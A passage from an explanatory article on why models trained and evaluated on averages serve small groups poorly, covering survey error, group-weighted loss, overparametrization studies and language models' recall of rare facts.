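# How models trained on aggregated data lose small populations, and how estimation methods can recover them

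## What it means for a model to lose a small group

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by an average, such as the percentage of test questions it answers correctly. A model can have a high average and still work badly for some of its users. Survey statisticians met a version of this problem long before machine learning. A national census misses some kinds of people more often than others, and a national survey may reach only a handful of people in a particular county, yet governments want reliable figures for those people and for that county. Statisticians have methods for both problems, and researchers who test AI systems have begun to borrow them.

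Suppose a model answers one question for each of a million users and gets 95% of them right. One group makes up 2% of the users, or 20,000 people, and the model is right for only 60% of them. It must then be right for about 95.7% of everyone else. If the group's accuracy drops to 50% and nothing else changes, the model's total accuracy falls to 94.8%. The total would be 93.8% if the model failed every member of the group and 95.7% if it did as well for the group as for everyone else, a difference of less than two points. A developer who wants a better total gains as much from one extra point of accuracy for the majority as from 49 extra points for the group. Yet the group, with 2% of the users, accounts for 8,000 of the 50,000 wrong answers, or 16%.

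### Shares and risks

A group here is any set of people or examples that we can distinguish from the rest, such as speakers of one language, patients over 70, or photographs from one make of scanner. Its group share is the fraction of either the population or the dataset that belongs to it. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) uses separate symbols for these two shares because they often differ. The group in the example is 2% of the users, but it might supply 0.5% of the training data.

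A loss is a number that scores how wrong one prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for numerical predictions, people often use the squared distance from the truth. The average loss to expect over a whole population is the model's risk, and the average over members of one group is the group risk. With the simple loss, the group risk in the example is 0.40, and the risk for everyone else is about 0.043. The total is a weighted average:

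total risk = sum over groups of (population share × group risk) = 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.043 ≈ 0.05

All the arithmetic about the total that hardly moves comes from this one line.

### Noise is not bias

Nobody observes a group risk directly. An evaluator has to estimate it, and an estimate can go wrong in two ways.

Say the evaluator picks 1,000 users at random, and 20 of them belong to the group. The true accuracy for the group is 60%, but 20 people might easily give 50% or 70%. If the evaluator could repeat the exercise many times, the results would scatter around 60%, typically missing by about 11 points. Variance measures that scatter: it is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Bias is the gap between that average and the truth, and here it is zero. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, combines the two:

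mean squared error = bias² + variance

A second evaluator collects 2,000 answers from the group, but only from members who write fluent English, and for them the model is right 80% of the time. This estimate has almost no scatter (under one point), but it is 20 points too high. Its mean squared error is about 0.04, the same as for a random sample of six people, compared with 0.012 for the 20 people picked at random.

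So "small-sample bias", a phrase people often use for poor results on small groups, is usually a misnomer. A small random sample makes an estimate noisy. It does not push the estimate in any particular direction. (The phrase has a proper technical use, since some formulas do come out wrong on average when the sample is small. A plain average is not one of them.)

Statisticians call these two problems sampling error and coverage error. Sampling error arises because an estimate rests on a finite random sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Coverage error arises because some people had no chance, or too small a chance, of entering the data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2021), a guide to the Bureau's large continuing household survey, warns that a bigger sample cannot reduce bias from systematic errors. Even a complete census can undercount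 people because of coverage error. The Bureau's published margins of error account only for sampling error, and its documentation for the 2020–2024 data describes the standard errors as only lower bounds on the total error.

The COVID-19 pandemic supplied an unusually clean test, because official vaccination counts gave surveys something to answer to. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with those counts. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first doses among US adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. An online panel with about 1,000 responses a wave, which recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by 4.2. The paper's formula for the error is

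error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where N is the size of the population, n the number of respondents, σ the spread of the true answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. In round numbers, with 250 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32, and σ for an evenly split yes-or-no question is 0.5. A correlation of just 0.01 then produces an error of 16 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was worth a random sample of fewer than ten people.

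In India, too, a larger survey was less accurate than a smaller one. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, and one with 2,700 respondents by 14%. Researchers can now add respondents at almost no cost by having a language model answer as if it were a person of a given kind, but adding more of these answers does not make a survey accurate either. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites work in which population estimates based only on synthetic answers had a bias of 24 to 86%. Correcting them with a small human sample reduced the bias to below 5%.

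Bias and variance also describe a trained model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, imagine training the same kind of model over and over, each time on a fresh random dataset of the same size, and split each group's error into three parts:

- Bias is the loss of the model's typical prediction, measured against the best possible prediction.
- Variance is the loss that appears because single training runs stray from the typical prediction.
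- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the recorded facts do not settle the outcome.

If two groups differ in variance, sample size is a likely reason, and more examples may help. If they differ in bias, the model is too rigid to fit both. If they differ in noise, someone has to measure something new about the people in those groups.

Bias against a group therefore needs a source other than a small sample. It can come from selective coverage, as with the fluent writers above, or from a model that forces different groups to share an answer. Statisticians also sometimes add bias on purpose through shrinkage, which reduces the variance of a noisy estimate by moving it toward a value predicted from other groups.

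### Four ways to lose a group

Knowing why a model fails a group helps in choosing a fix. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that underrates female job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but his model doesn't improve because it learns from human ratings, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

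A group may be missing from the data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify people with high incomes in a standard dataset where about a third of the people are women. They removed some or all of the women from the training data but kept them in the test data. With every woman present, the model found high earners more often among men than among women, by a gap of 0.08. The gap was 0.09 with 80% of the women removed and 0.21 with all of them removed. Women are not a small group in this dataset, and the test measured them separately, so the gap widened only because they were missing from the training data.

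Removing a group from the training data often does no detectable damage, though. In five of the eight comparisons that Ceccon and colleagues ran, removing the disadvantaged group completely made no statistically significant difference, and in one the gap narrowed. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly mixed results from varying the data for the last stage of training. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients with or without their images. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if that stage had included none of them. (The models had already trained on a random mix of data, so this is weaker evidence about what happens when a group is missing from training entirely.) Missing data hurts when the group differs from the others in a way that matters for the task, and the number of people in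 each group doesn't show whether it does.

The second way a model can lose a small group is for the group to have little weight in the objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Most models come from average-loss training, which picks the model with the lowest mean loss over all training examples. Suppose a model must give everyone the same number, and the right number is 0 for 98% of people and 1 for the other 2%. With squared loss, the best single answer is 0.02, which gives the majority a loss of 0.0004 and the small group a loss of about 0.96. The data include everyone, and adding more examples in the same proportions would not change the answer.

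The damage in that case requires both a model that cannot give the groups different answers and an objective in which one group counts for little. Suresh and Guttag describe a possible real example of the first condition. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, so one shared model may suit no group well even if the training data represent all of them equally. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves more generally that a model too limited to represent a good solution for some group will keep failing that group even with unlimited data.

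A group may also be present and fully counted but have too few examples for a reliable estimate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) chose between models by their average group accuracy, which weights all groups equally, whatever their size. But in all datasets except one, each minority group had only two examples in the data used for that choice. With two examples, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true accuracy is 60%, the estimate will be 100% about a third of the time and 0% about one time in six. Equal weighting does not help much when the estimates are this noisy, and the average turned out to be a poor guide to performance on the test data.

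Than argues that training on finite data alone must produce unequal results, even when the labels are perfect and a perfect rule exists. Rare groups are plausibly harder to learn, but the theorem gives little support for the claim that unequal results are unavoidable. It shows that in the worst case the expected ratio between the two groups' risks is at least one quarter, and equal risks, which give a ratio of one, also satisfy that bound.

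Finally, a group can disappear in the reporting. The developers of the earlier model, which is right 95% of the time overall and 60% of the time for the group, might also have a second candidate that is right 90% of the time for the group and 95% for everyone else, or 94.9% overall. Developers who see only the totals will keep the first model, which is 30 points worse for the group and only 0.7 points better for everyone else. They may have thousands of test cases from the group and still make this choice because nobody computed the group's accuracy separately.

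Some published benchmarks could have hidden failures of this kind. Suresh and Guttag point to two collections of face images in which dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures. A system could fail on every one of those faces and still score 92.6% or 95.6%. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the medical example of a model with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer, and adds that industry leaderboards rarely break down their scores. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group or type of task. This costs money because every extra outcome may require another query to the system and another grade for its response, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. Splitting up a test set also leaves fewer cases in each group,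 so solving the fourth problem can cause the third.

A model can also fail a group in ways other than these four. The prejudiced job ratings fit none of them, and wrong labels can do a lot of harm. When Ceccon and colleagues kept all the women in the income data but relabeled a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, just as it had when they removed every woman. Outcomes for some groups are also harder to predict, whatever the data.

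### Small groups and sparse samples

A small group makes up a low share of the population, while a sparsely sampled group has few examples in the data. A small group can have many examples and a large group can have few, though people use the two terms interchangeably.

China and India are the two most populous countries, but according to Suresh and Guttag, 1% of the images in ImageNet come from China and 2.1% from India. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labeled pictures that researchers have used for years to train image classifiers. China's share is about 12,000 pictures, an average of about 12 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For several categories, including "bridegroom", classifiers trained on ImageNet do worse on pictures from India than on those from North America.

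In the other direction, a hospital may treat 300 patients with a rare disease and hold complete records on every one. The group is tiny, and a description of those 300 has no sampling error. (A prediction about the next patient still does, because for that purpose the 300 are a sample.)

In school test data, a group's share can stay low while its count changes. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines automatic scoring of short science answers in California, including top-scoring answers from pupils still learning English. On the median question, 3.76% of English learners' answers earned the top score. A typical smaller question had about 200 answers from English learners, and after the usual split into training and test data, the test set held three or fewer top-scoring ones, too few to measure how the scoring model treated them. Five very large questions had around 30,000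 answers each from English learners. Top-scoring answers were similarly rare there, but numbered between 713 and 3,658 per question, which was enough to estimate the model's treatment of them.

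## Does minimizing average loss underweight small groups?

A popular explanation for poor results on small groups blames average-loss training itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write that minority groups contribute less to the training objective and so tend to suffer higher loss. This looks like simple arithmetic, but it takes four claims to get there:

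1. The average loss is the sum of the group risks, each multiplied by the group's share.
2. The groups need different predictions.
3. One model cannot give both groups what they need, because it is too simple or because its inputs do not reveal who belongs to which group.
4. The model with the lowest average loss therefore favors the larger group.

At least when data are unlimited, even a weight of one in a million does not make the model's predictions worse for a group if all groups need the same predictions or the model can make different predictions for each.

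### Where the weights come from

The average training loss splits by group just as the total risk does, except that the weights are shares of the dataset instead of the population. If n_g of the n training examples come from group g, then

average training loss = sum over groups of (n_g / n) × (average loss on the group's examples)

Grouping the losses only changes the order in which we add them, so the equation holds for any model, any loss and any way of dividing people into groups. A group with 2% of the users but 0.5% of the training data therefore has a weight of 0.5%.

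The number of examples from a group determines both its weight in the average loss and how much a developer can learn about it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) treats these two effects separately. A lender could collect extra repayment records from one group to measure it better, then scale down the loss on each of the group's records so that its total weight stays the same.

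Using the mean loss is also a choice. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, survey methods that use other features of the losses, such as their median, their variance or the size of the worst ones. They see little reason to stick to the mean beyond convenience and tradition. Some alternatives would be worse for small groups, though. A model that gets 90% of people exactly right has a median loss of zero, however badly it does on the other 10%.

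### One number for two groups

The simplest conflict is the one already described, in which a model must give everyone the same number, c. This time the small group has a 10% share and a mean outcome of 1, and the large group has a 90% share and a mean outcome of 0. People also vary around their group's mean, but that adds the same amount to the squared loss whatever c is, so we can leave it out and look only at the excess loss:

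average excess loss = 0.1 × (1 − c)² + 0.9 × c²

The average excess loss, 0.1 × (1 − c)² + 0.9 × c², is lowest where 0.1 × (1 − c) equals 0.9 × c, which gives c = 0.1. The small group then has an excess loss of 0.9² = 0.81, the large group has 0.1² = 0.01, and the average is 0.09. The large group has nine times the weight of the small group, but the small group has 81 times the excess loss because the loss is the square of the distance.

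With equal weights, the best answer would be 0.5 and each group would have an excess loss of 0.25. This would help the small group but raise the average excess loss over the whole population from 0.09 to 0.25.

The choice of loss also matters. Suppose everyone's outcome equals their group's mean and the loss is the unsquared distance from the truth. The average loss is then 0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × c, or 0.1 + 0.8c, which is lowest at c = 0. The small group's mean has no effect on the answer, and the same would be true if the group's share were 49%. Hashimoto and colleagues give a version of this example with a 10% minority, in which minimizing average loss gives almost exactly the majority's value.

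Now let the model use group membership as an input, so that it can give the small group one number, a, and the large group another, b. With squared loss the objective becomes

0.1 × (1 − a)² + 0.9 × b²

The number a appears only in the first term, so the best choice is a = 1 whatever the weight on that term. Likewise, the best choice for b is 0. Both excess losses are then zero. We could change 0.1 to 0.000001 and get the same two answers.

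In a middle case, the inputs give only partial information about group membership. Suppose 80% of the small group live in certain postcodes, but so do 20% of everyone else. The best predictions are then about 0.31 for people in those postcodes and 0.03 for people elsewhere. The small group's excess loss falls from 0.81 to 0.57, and the large group's rises from 0.01 to 0.02. A larger model cannot improve on this, because it has only the postcode to predict from.

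The larger group does not always dominate, even in a real conflict. Suppose a model predicts an outcome by multiplying one feature by a slope, and the two groups have different ideal slopes. A formula in Fallah and colleagues implies that the best common slope is a weighted average of the two, where each weight is the group's share times the average squared value of the feature in that group. If the smaller group has a 10% share and its average squared value is nine times as high, the weights are equal and the common slope is halfway between the two ideal slopes. The smaller group still has nine times the excess loss, because the same error in the slope adds more loss where the feature takes large values.

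### Does enough capacity remove the conflict?

Modern neural networks are large enough to represent very complicated rules, so they may be able to give each group its own answer. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) partly supports this with a theorem about networks that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Such a network is calibrated if about 30% of the people to whom it gives a probability of 30% turn out to be a yes, and likewise for other probabilities. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of a large family of groups.

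The family consists of every group that a network with k nodes could pick out from the inputs. The theorem is that for nearly every size n, the network with the lowest average loss among all networks with n nodes is approximately multicalibrated for those groups. The proof starts with a network whose predictions are too low, on average, for some group in the family. Attaching the k-node network that picks out the group, and using it to raise the predictions, produces a slightly larger network with a lower loss. But the lowest possible loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so a few more nodes can reduce it by much at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, the original network could not have been the best one.

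This kind of error caused the small group's excess loss of 0.81 in the two-group example. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect that capacity can remove a conflict between groups, provided the inputs reveal who is in which group.

However, the guarantee is much weaker for small groups. It limits a group's average error multiplied by its share of the population. If that product is at most 0.01, the average prediction for a 10% group can be off by at most 10 percentage points, but for a 1% group the limit is 100 points, the largest error possible. Guaranteeing 10 points for the 1% group requires allowing 100 times as many network sizes at which the theorem may fail. For groups that a 100-node network can pick out, that means about 100 million sizes instead of about a million. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest true loss, and it does not cover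 how many examples this would take. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks".

Sometimes the law limits what a model can do for each group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and Fallah and colleagues note that people commonly read it as ruling out separate models for different groups. They add that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. A lender restricted to one model may have to compromise between groups, however large the model is, unless its other inputs reveal group membership.

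Larger language models show smaller performance gaps in some tests and larger gaps in others. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models, all small by current standards, with increasing amounts of computation. Performance on different academic subjects became more equal as the models grew, while gaps between regional varieties of English changed in ways that depended on each variety's population size. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test of AI agents, the differences in accuracy between languages were smaller for the largest models in two families and grew with size in three others.

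In some of these comparisons, the larger models also had different training data and methods, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of capacity. Still, they suggest that size alone does not make a model equally good for everyone.

### What remains when a group has few examples

Increasing a model's capacity can reduce approximation error, which is the gap in loss between the best possible prediction and the best model of the kind being trained. It does not address the other source of excess loss, estimation error, which is the gap between that best model and the one training produces from a finite dataset. Unlimited data would remove estimation error but leave approximation error unchanged.

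In the two-group example, using a single number gives the small group an approximation error of 0.81. Using a separate number for each group removes that error, but both numbers have to be estimated from data. Suppose outcomes in each group have a variance of 1, and the dataset has 100 people from the small group and 900 from the large one. The expected squared error of an average of n outcomes is 1/n, so the excess loss is 0.01 for the small group and about 0.001 for the large one. With only 50 people in the same proportions, it would be 0.2 and about 0.02.

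The small group's excess loss is still nine times the large group's, but underweighting is not the cause. Multiplying the loss on each of the small group's examples by nine would not change the best estimate for the group, which is the average of its own outcomes. Only more examples or information from elsewhere would help. If the dataset grows to a million people, the small group's excess loss falls to 0.00001, even if its share stays at 10%.

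Separate predictions can hurt a small group. If the two means differ by 0.1 instead of 1, using a shared number adds only 0.0081 to the small group's average loss. The group's own average would be more accurate only with about 124 or more examples. With fewer, the shared number is more accurate for the group, and small-area estimation builds on this fact.

When groups do share a model, they also share its estimation error. Fallah and colleagues study this in linear regression, fitting one set of coefficients to two groups whose features relate to the outcome differently. They describe the possible compromises with a fairness-accuracy frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model lowers either group's risk or the gap between the two risks without raising another of these three quantities. In the example with one number for everyone, every c from 0 to 1 is on the frontier, and average-loss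 training gives c = 0.1. With finite data, a developer can only estimate the intended point on the frontier.

One might expect equal numbers of examples to expose both groups equally to estimation error. Fallah and colleagues show that these are distinct goals. With a single feature, their result comes down to

expected extra loss for a group = (average squared error of the slope) × (average squared value of the feature in the group)

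Both groups share one slope, so examples from either can reduce its error. The extra loss that error causes in each group depends on the feature's average square there. If the average square is 4 in one group and 1 in the other, the first group's expected extra loss is four times as large, even if both supplied the same number of examples. When the average squares are equal, the expected extra losses are too, even if one group supplied far more data.

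This result assumes that the developer already knows how the features vary and co-vary within each group. If the developer has to estimate this from the same data, that adds another error, which grows with the distance between the groups' ideal coefficients.

Estimation error can also shift loss between groups by much more than it raises the average. Suppose a sample contains 11% from the small group instead of 10%, and the estimate of c is 0.11. The average excess loss rises by only 0.0001, from 0.09 to 0.0901, but the small group's excess loss falls by 0.0179 and the large group's rises by 0.0021. With 9% in the sample, the shift would go the other way. Near the best value of c, these gains and losses almost cancel in the average, so it is hard to tell from the average which group gained.

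### Larger models and minority groups

Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether larger models are bad for minorities. The debate is about overparametrized models, which have enough adjustable parameters to fit every training example perfectly.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether someone has blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The researchers varied model size and recorded the error rate of the worst-performing group. The groups with the fewest examples, blond men and waterbirds on land, had the highest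 error rates in the large models.

The models were trained either by minimizing ordinary average loss or by reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally.

| Error rate for the worst group | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training, all sizes | above 50% | about 44% or more |
| Reweighting, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
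| Reweighting, models that fit all training data | above 60% at the largest sizes | 42.4% at best |

The well-known finding that larger models do worse on minorities comes from models trained with reweighting. With average-loss training, the worst group did badly at every model size, while the average error kept improving, down to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. In small models, giving the groups equal weight cut the worst group's error on CelebA from more than half to about a quarter, so the popular explanation that average loss underweights small groups seems right for models of that size.

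Giving the minority's examples more weight fails for large models. These models made no errors on the minority's training examples, so the extra weight had little left to correct. In the simplified setting that Sagawa and colleagues analyze, a linear classifier that can fit all the training data ends up the same with or without the weights. Large models still do badly on new examples from the minority, because a model can fit the training examples in a way that does not carry over to other members of the group.

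Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this happens because training favors solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. A rule based on the background classifies nearly all the birds correctly, so the model only has to memorize the few exceptions. The bird itself may be harder to recognize in the image, in which case a rule based on it would leave more examples to memorize across all groups.

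"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" tested models of different sizes on 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them from the majority. The worst group's error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When the groups were equal in size, or noise replaced the misleading feature, the large models did best. The paper also proves that if the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data and the noise levels meet certain conditions, a large enough linear model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong.

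Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, conclude that under average-loss training, larger models generally help minorities or do them no harm. Models trained this way already serve the minority poorly, and the researchers do not dispute that larger ones still do. They warn practitioners not to treat a larger model as a remedy. Sagawa and colleagues also found no clear harm from size under average-loss training.

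Maity and colleagues' two groups have the same distribution of features, but the features predict different outcomes in each group. No model of any size can tell the groups apart, so none can fit both. Even so, in their analysis of a simple two-layer network that predicts a number, larger models had the same or lower minority risk.

They found exceptions in purely linear models with little noise, where the minority did worse as the model grew, and in classification, where the effect of size depended on how similar the groups were. Larger classification models helped the minority when the features mostly predicted the same answer in both groups, and harmed it when they mostly predicted opposite answers. The second case resembles the Waterbirds data, where a water background predicts a waterbird well in the majority but poorly in the minority. The type of task and the relation between the groups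 therefore explain part of the disagreement, and the training objective explains most of the rest.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) later brought some of these results together. It compares the gap between two groups when they share one model with the gap when each has its own. The shared model can have the larger gap, even when the groups are the same size. Some gaps remain however many parameters the model has. Stopping training early or penalizing large parameter values (regularization) can reduce the gap in some cases. The theory covers only a simplified, linear kind of network, and Subramonian and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms could differ in nonlinear ones.

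### When badly served users leave

So far the groups' shares have been fixed. In a product that learns from its own users, they can change. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term representation disparity for a model with low overall risk and high risk for some group with a small share. They then ask what happens if people who get poor results stop using the product:

users next round = users this round × fraction who stay + new users

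The calculation applies to each group separately. It assumes that fewer people stay when their group's risk is higher, that new users arrive at a constant rate, and that the developer retrains the model every round on its current users. Under those conditions, a small group can lose users and therefore weight in the objective, which makes its predictions worse and drives away more users.

Minimizing average loss can underweight a group even when the groups start out equal. Suppose half the users need the answer 1 and half need −1, and the model gives everyone the average, 0. Both groups have a squared loss of 1. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), or 37% here. If one group gets slightly ahead by chance, the average moves toward that group's answer, more of its members stay, and its lead grows by about 10% each round until the model serves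 only that group.

The outcome depends heavily on how strongly people react to the loss. If they are twice as sensitive to it, only 14% stay each round. Newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups, then make up 86% of the users. If one group gets ahead by chance, its lead shrinks by about a third each round, so the groups stay balanced.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that serves two groups. Each group gains 1,000 new users per round, and the fraction of its users who stay equals the classifier's accuracy on that group. The first classifier worked well for both groups, but with repeated training to minimize average loss, accuracy on one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. A form of worst-group training that does not need to know who belongs to which group kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

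For their test with people, they trained a program that suggests the next word as someone types. The training data was 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions to produce different versions of the program. Each version based its suggestions only on the previous word, which gave little indication of which variety the writer was using. They then asked 1,000 online workers to each retype ten tweets using one version, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it.

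From these answers they calculated what would happen over time. The alternative method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 under average-loss training to 4.0, and the fraction who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. The majority's figures fell slightly. This is decent evidence that average-loss training can leave a minority worse off than it needs to be, but weaker evidence that minorities shrink in real products, because nobody observed users leaving and the workers were retyping tweets the researchers had assigned them, regardless of the variety they spoke themselves.

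### Which claims need evidence

The decomposition of average loss is true by definition. Whether the groups need different predictions depends on the people and the task, and whether one model can supply them depends on its inputs, its size, how developers train it and sometimes the law. Even when all these premises hold, it follows that the model favors the larger group only in simple cases, such as predicting a single number with squared loss. A small group can influence the model more than its share of the data would suggest if its features take large values, and in a model that fits all its training data, the groups' weights in the average may hardly matter.

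A developer can get some idea of the cause by comparing the group's loss on training data and new data. If the loss is high on the training data, the model may be a compromise between groups, in which case a larger weight or a feature that better indicates group membership could help. The group's outcomes may also just be hard to predict. If the loss is near zero on the training data but high on new examples, as it was for blond men in the largest CelebA models, a larger weight will probably do little.

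## Rare facts and small languages in language models

Some facts and languages appear in web text millions of times as often as others, so language models are a good place to check whether models actually perform worse on data with small weights. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Its loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training minimizes the mean loss over all tokens. The amount of text about a fact or in a language therefore acts as its weight, without anyone choosing it.

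If the training text has a trillion tokens and mentions someone's birthplace in ten sentences, a model that gives the right town a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on the town's name each time. Memorizing the town brings that loss close to zero, which lowers the average loss per token by about 46 trillionths. Learning an equally surprising fact that appears a million times lowers the average 100,000 times as much.

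Even so, a large enough model could store both facts, because they do not conflict.

### Accuracy and the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared accuracy on quiz questions with the number of training documents that could have supplied the answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

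The counts are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?* that searching for exact phrases, by contrast, misses the same fact when it is stated in other words.

Models probably don't do worse on rare questions just because those questions are harder, since people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents, but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model was already bad at those. This is good evidence that the documents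 themselves affect accuracy.

Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Their introduction gives 10^15 as an example of the size needed. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither is much use as a forecast.

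Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 newer models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a stand-in for how common it was in the training data. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

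where P is the number of parameters in billions, S the number of works on the topic, and σ a curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The ratio of the two coefficients implies that a topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large for the same quality. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores.

The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works in the database, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Part of that gap probably comes from the task, because a perfect list of ten works can include any of those on climate change but needs almost a third of those on rural dropout. The study is correlational and covers only English.

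### How far into the tail newer models reach

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) introduces a test of 1,400 questions about obscure facts, such as the year a minor museum opened, or a little-known computer scientist's research field along with one paper, system, institution or co-author. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them to answer correctly.

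Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing them on six models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, since these often turned out to be ambiguous. The last column below shows how many percentage points accuracy rises when an open model is ten times as large.

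| Tier | First model to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

The gains are largest in the middle tiers, because most models already answer questions about common facts correctly and few open models are large enough to answer those about the rarest. Newer commercial models do better on rare facts. In tier 6, GPT-5 answered 43.9% of questions correctly and its successor, GPT-5.5, answered 67.4%. The best models reached 22–28% in tier 7, though some of those correct answers came from lucky guesses and a few easy questions misplaced in that tier.

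Using models to define the tiers creates part of the link between size and score. It also inflates the scores of the six models used, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the main comparison. Accuracy over all tiers rises about 16 points per tenfold increase in size, and this trend holds up well when each open model is predicted from the others.

A model's age matters much less than its size for recalling rare facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, a smaller set of models gained about two points a month at a given size. So small models have become much better at reasoning without learning noticeably more rare facts.

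The test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it understates what cautious models have learned. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but in tier 5 the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. The newer model may still contain some of the facts it didn't give.

Li's results also show that how often a fact is mentioned matters more than how famous its subject is. People often mention a famous bridge, for example, but seldom mention when it opened. For well-known places and institutions, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding or opening year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

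### Which explanations have evidence

A common explanation for why language models learn rare facts poorly is gradient dilution. The gradient determines how training changes each parameter, and a rare fact contributes to it only occasionally. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes these contributions as sparse, noisy and easily overwritten by later updates.

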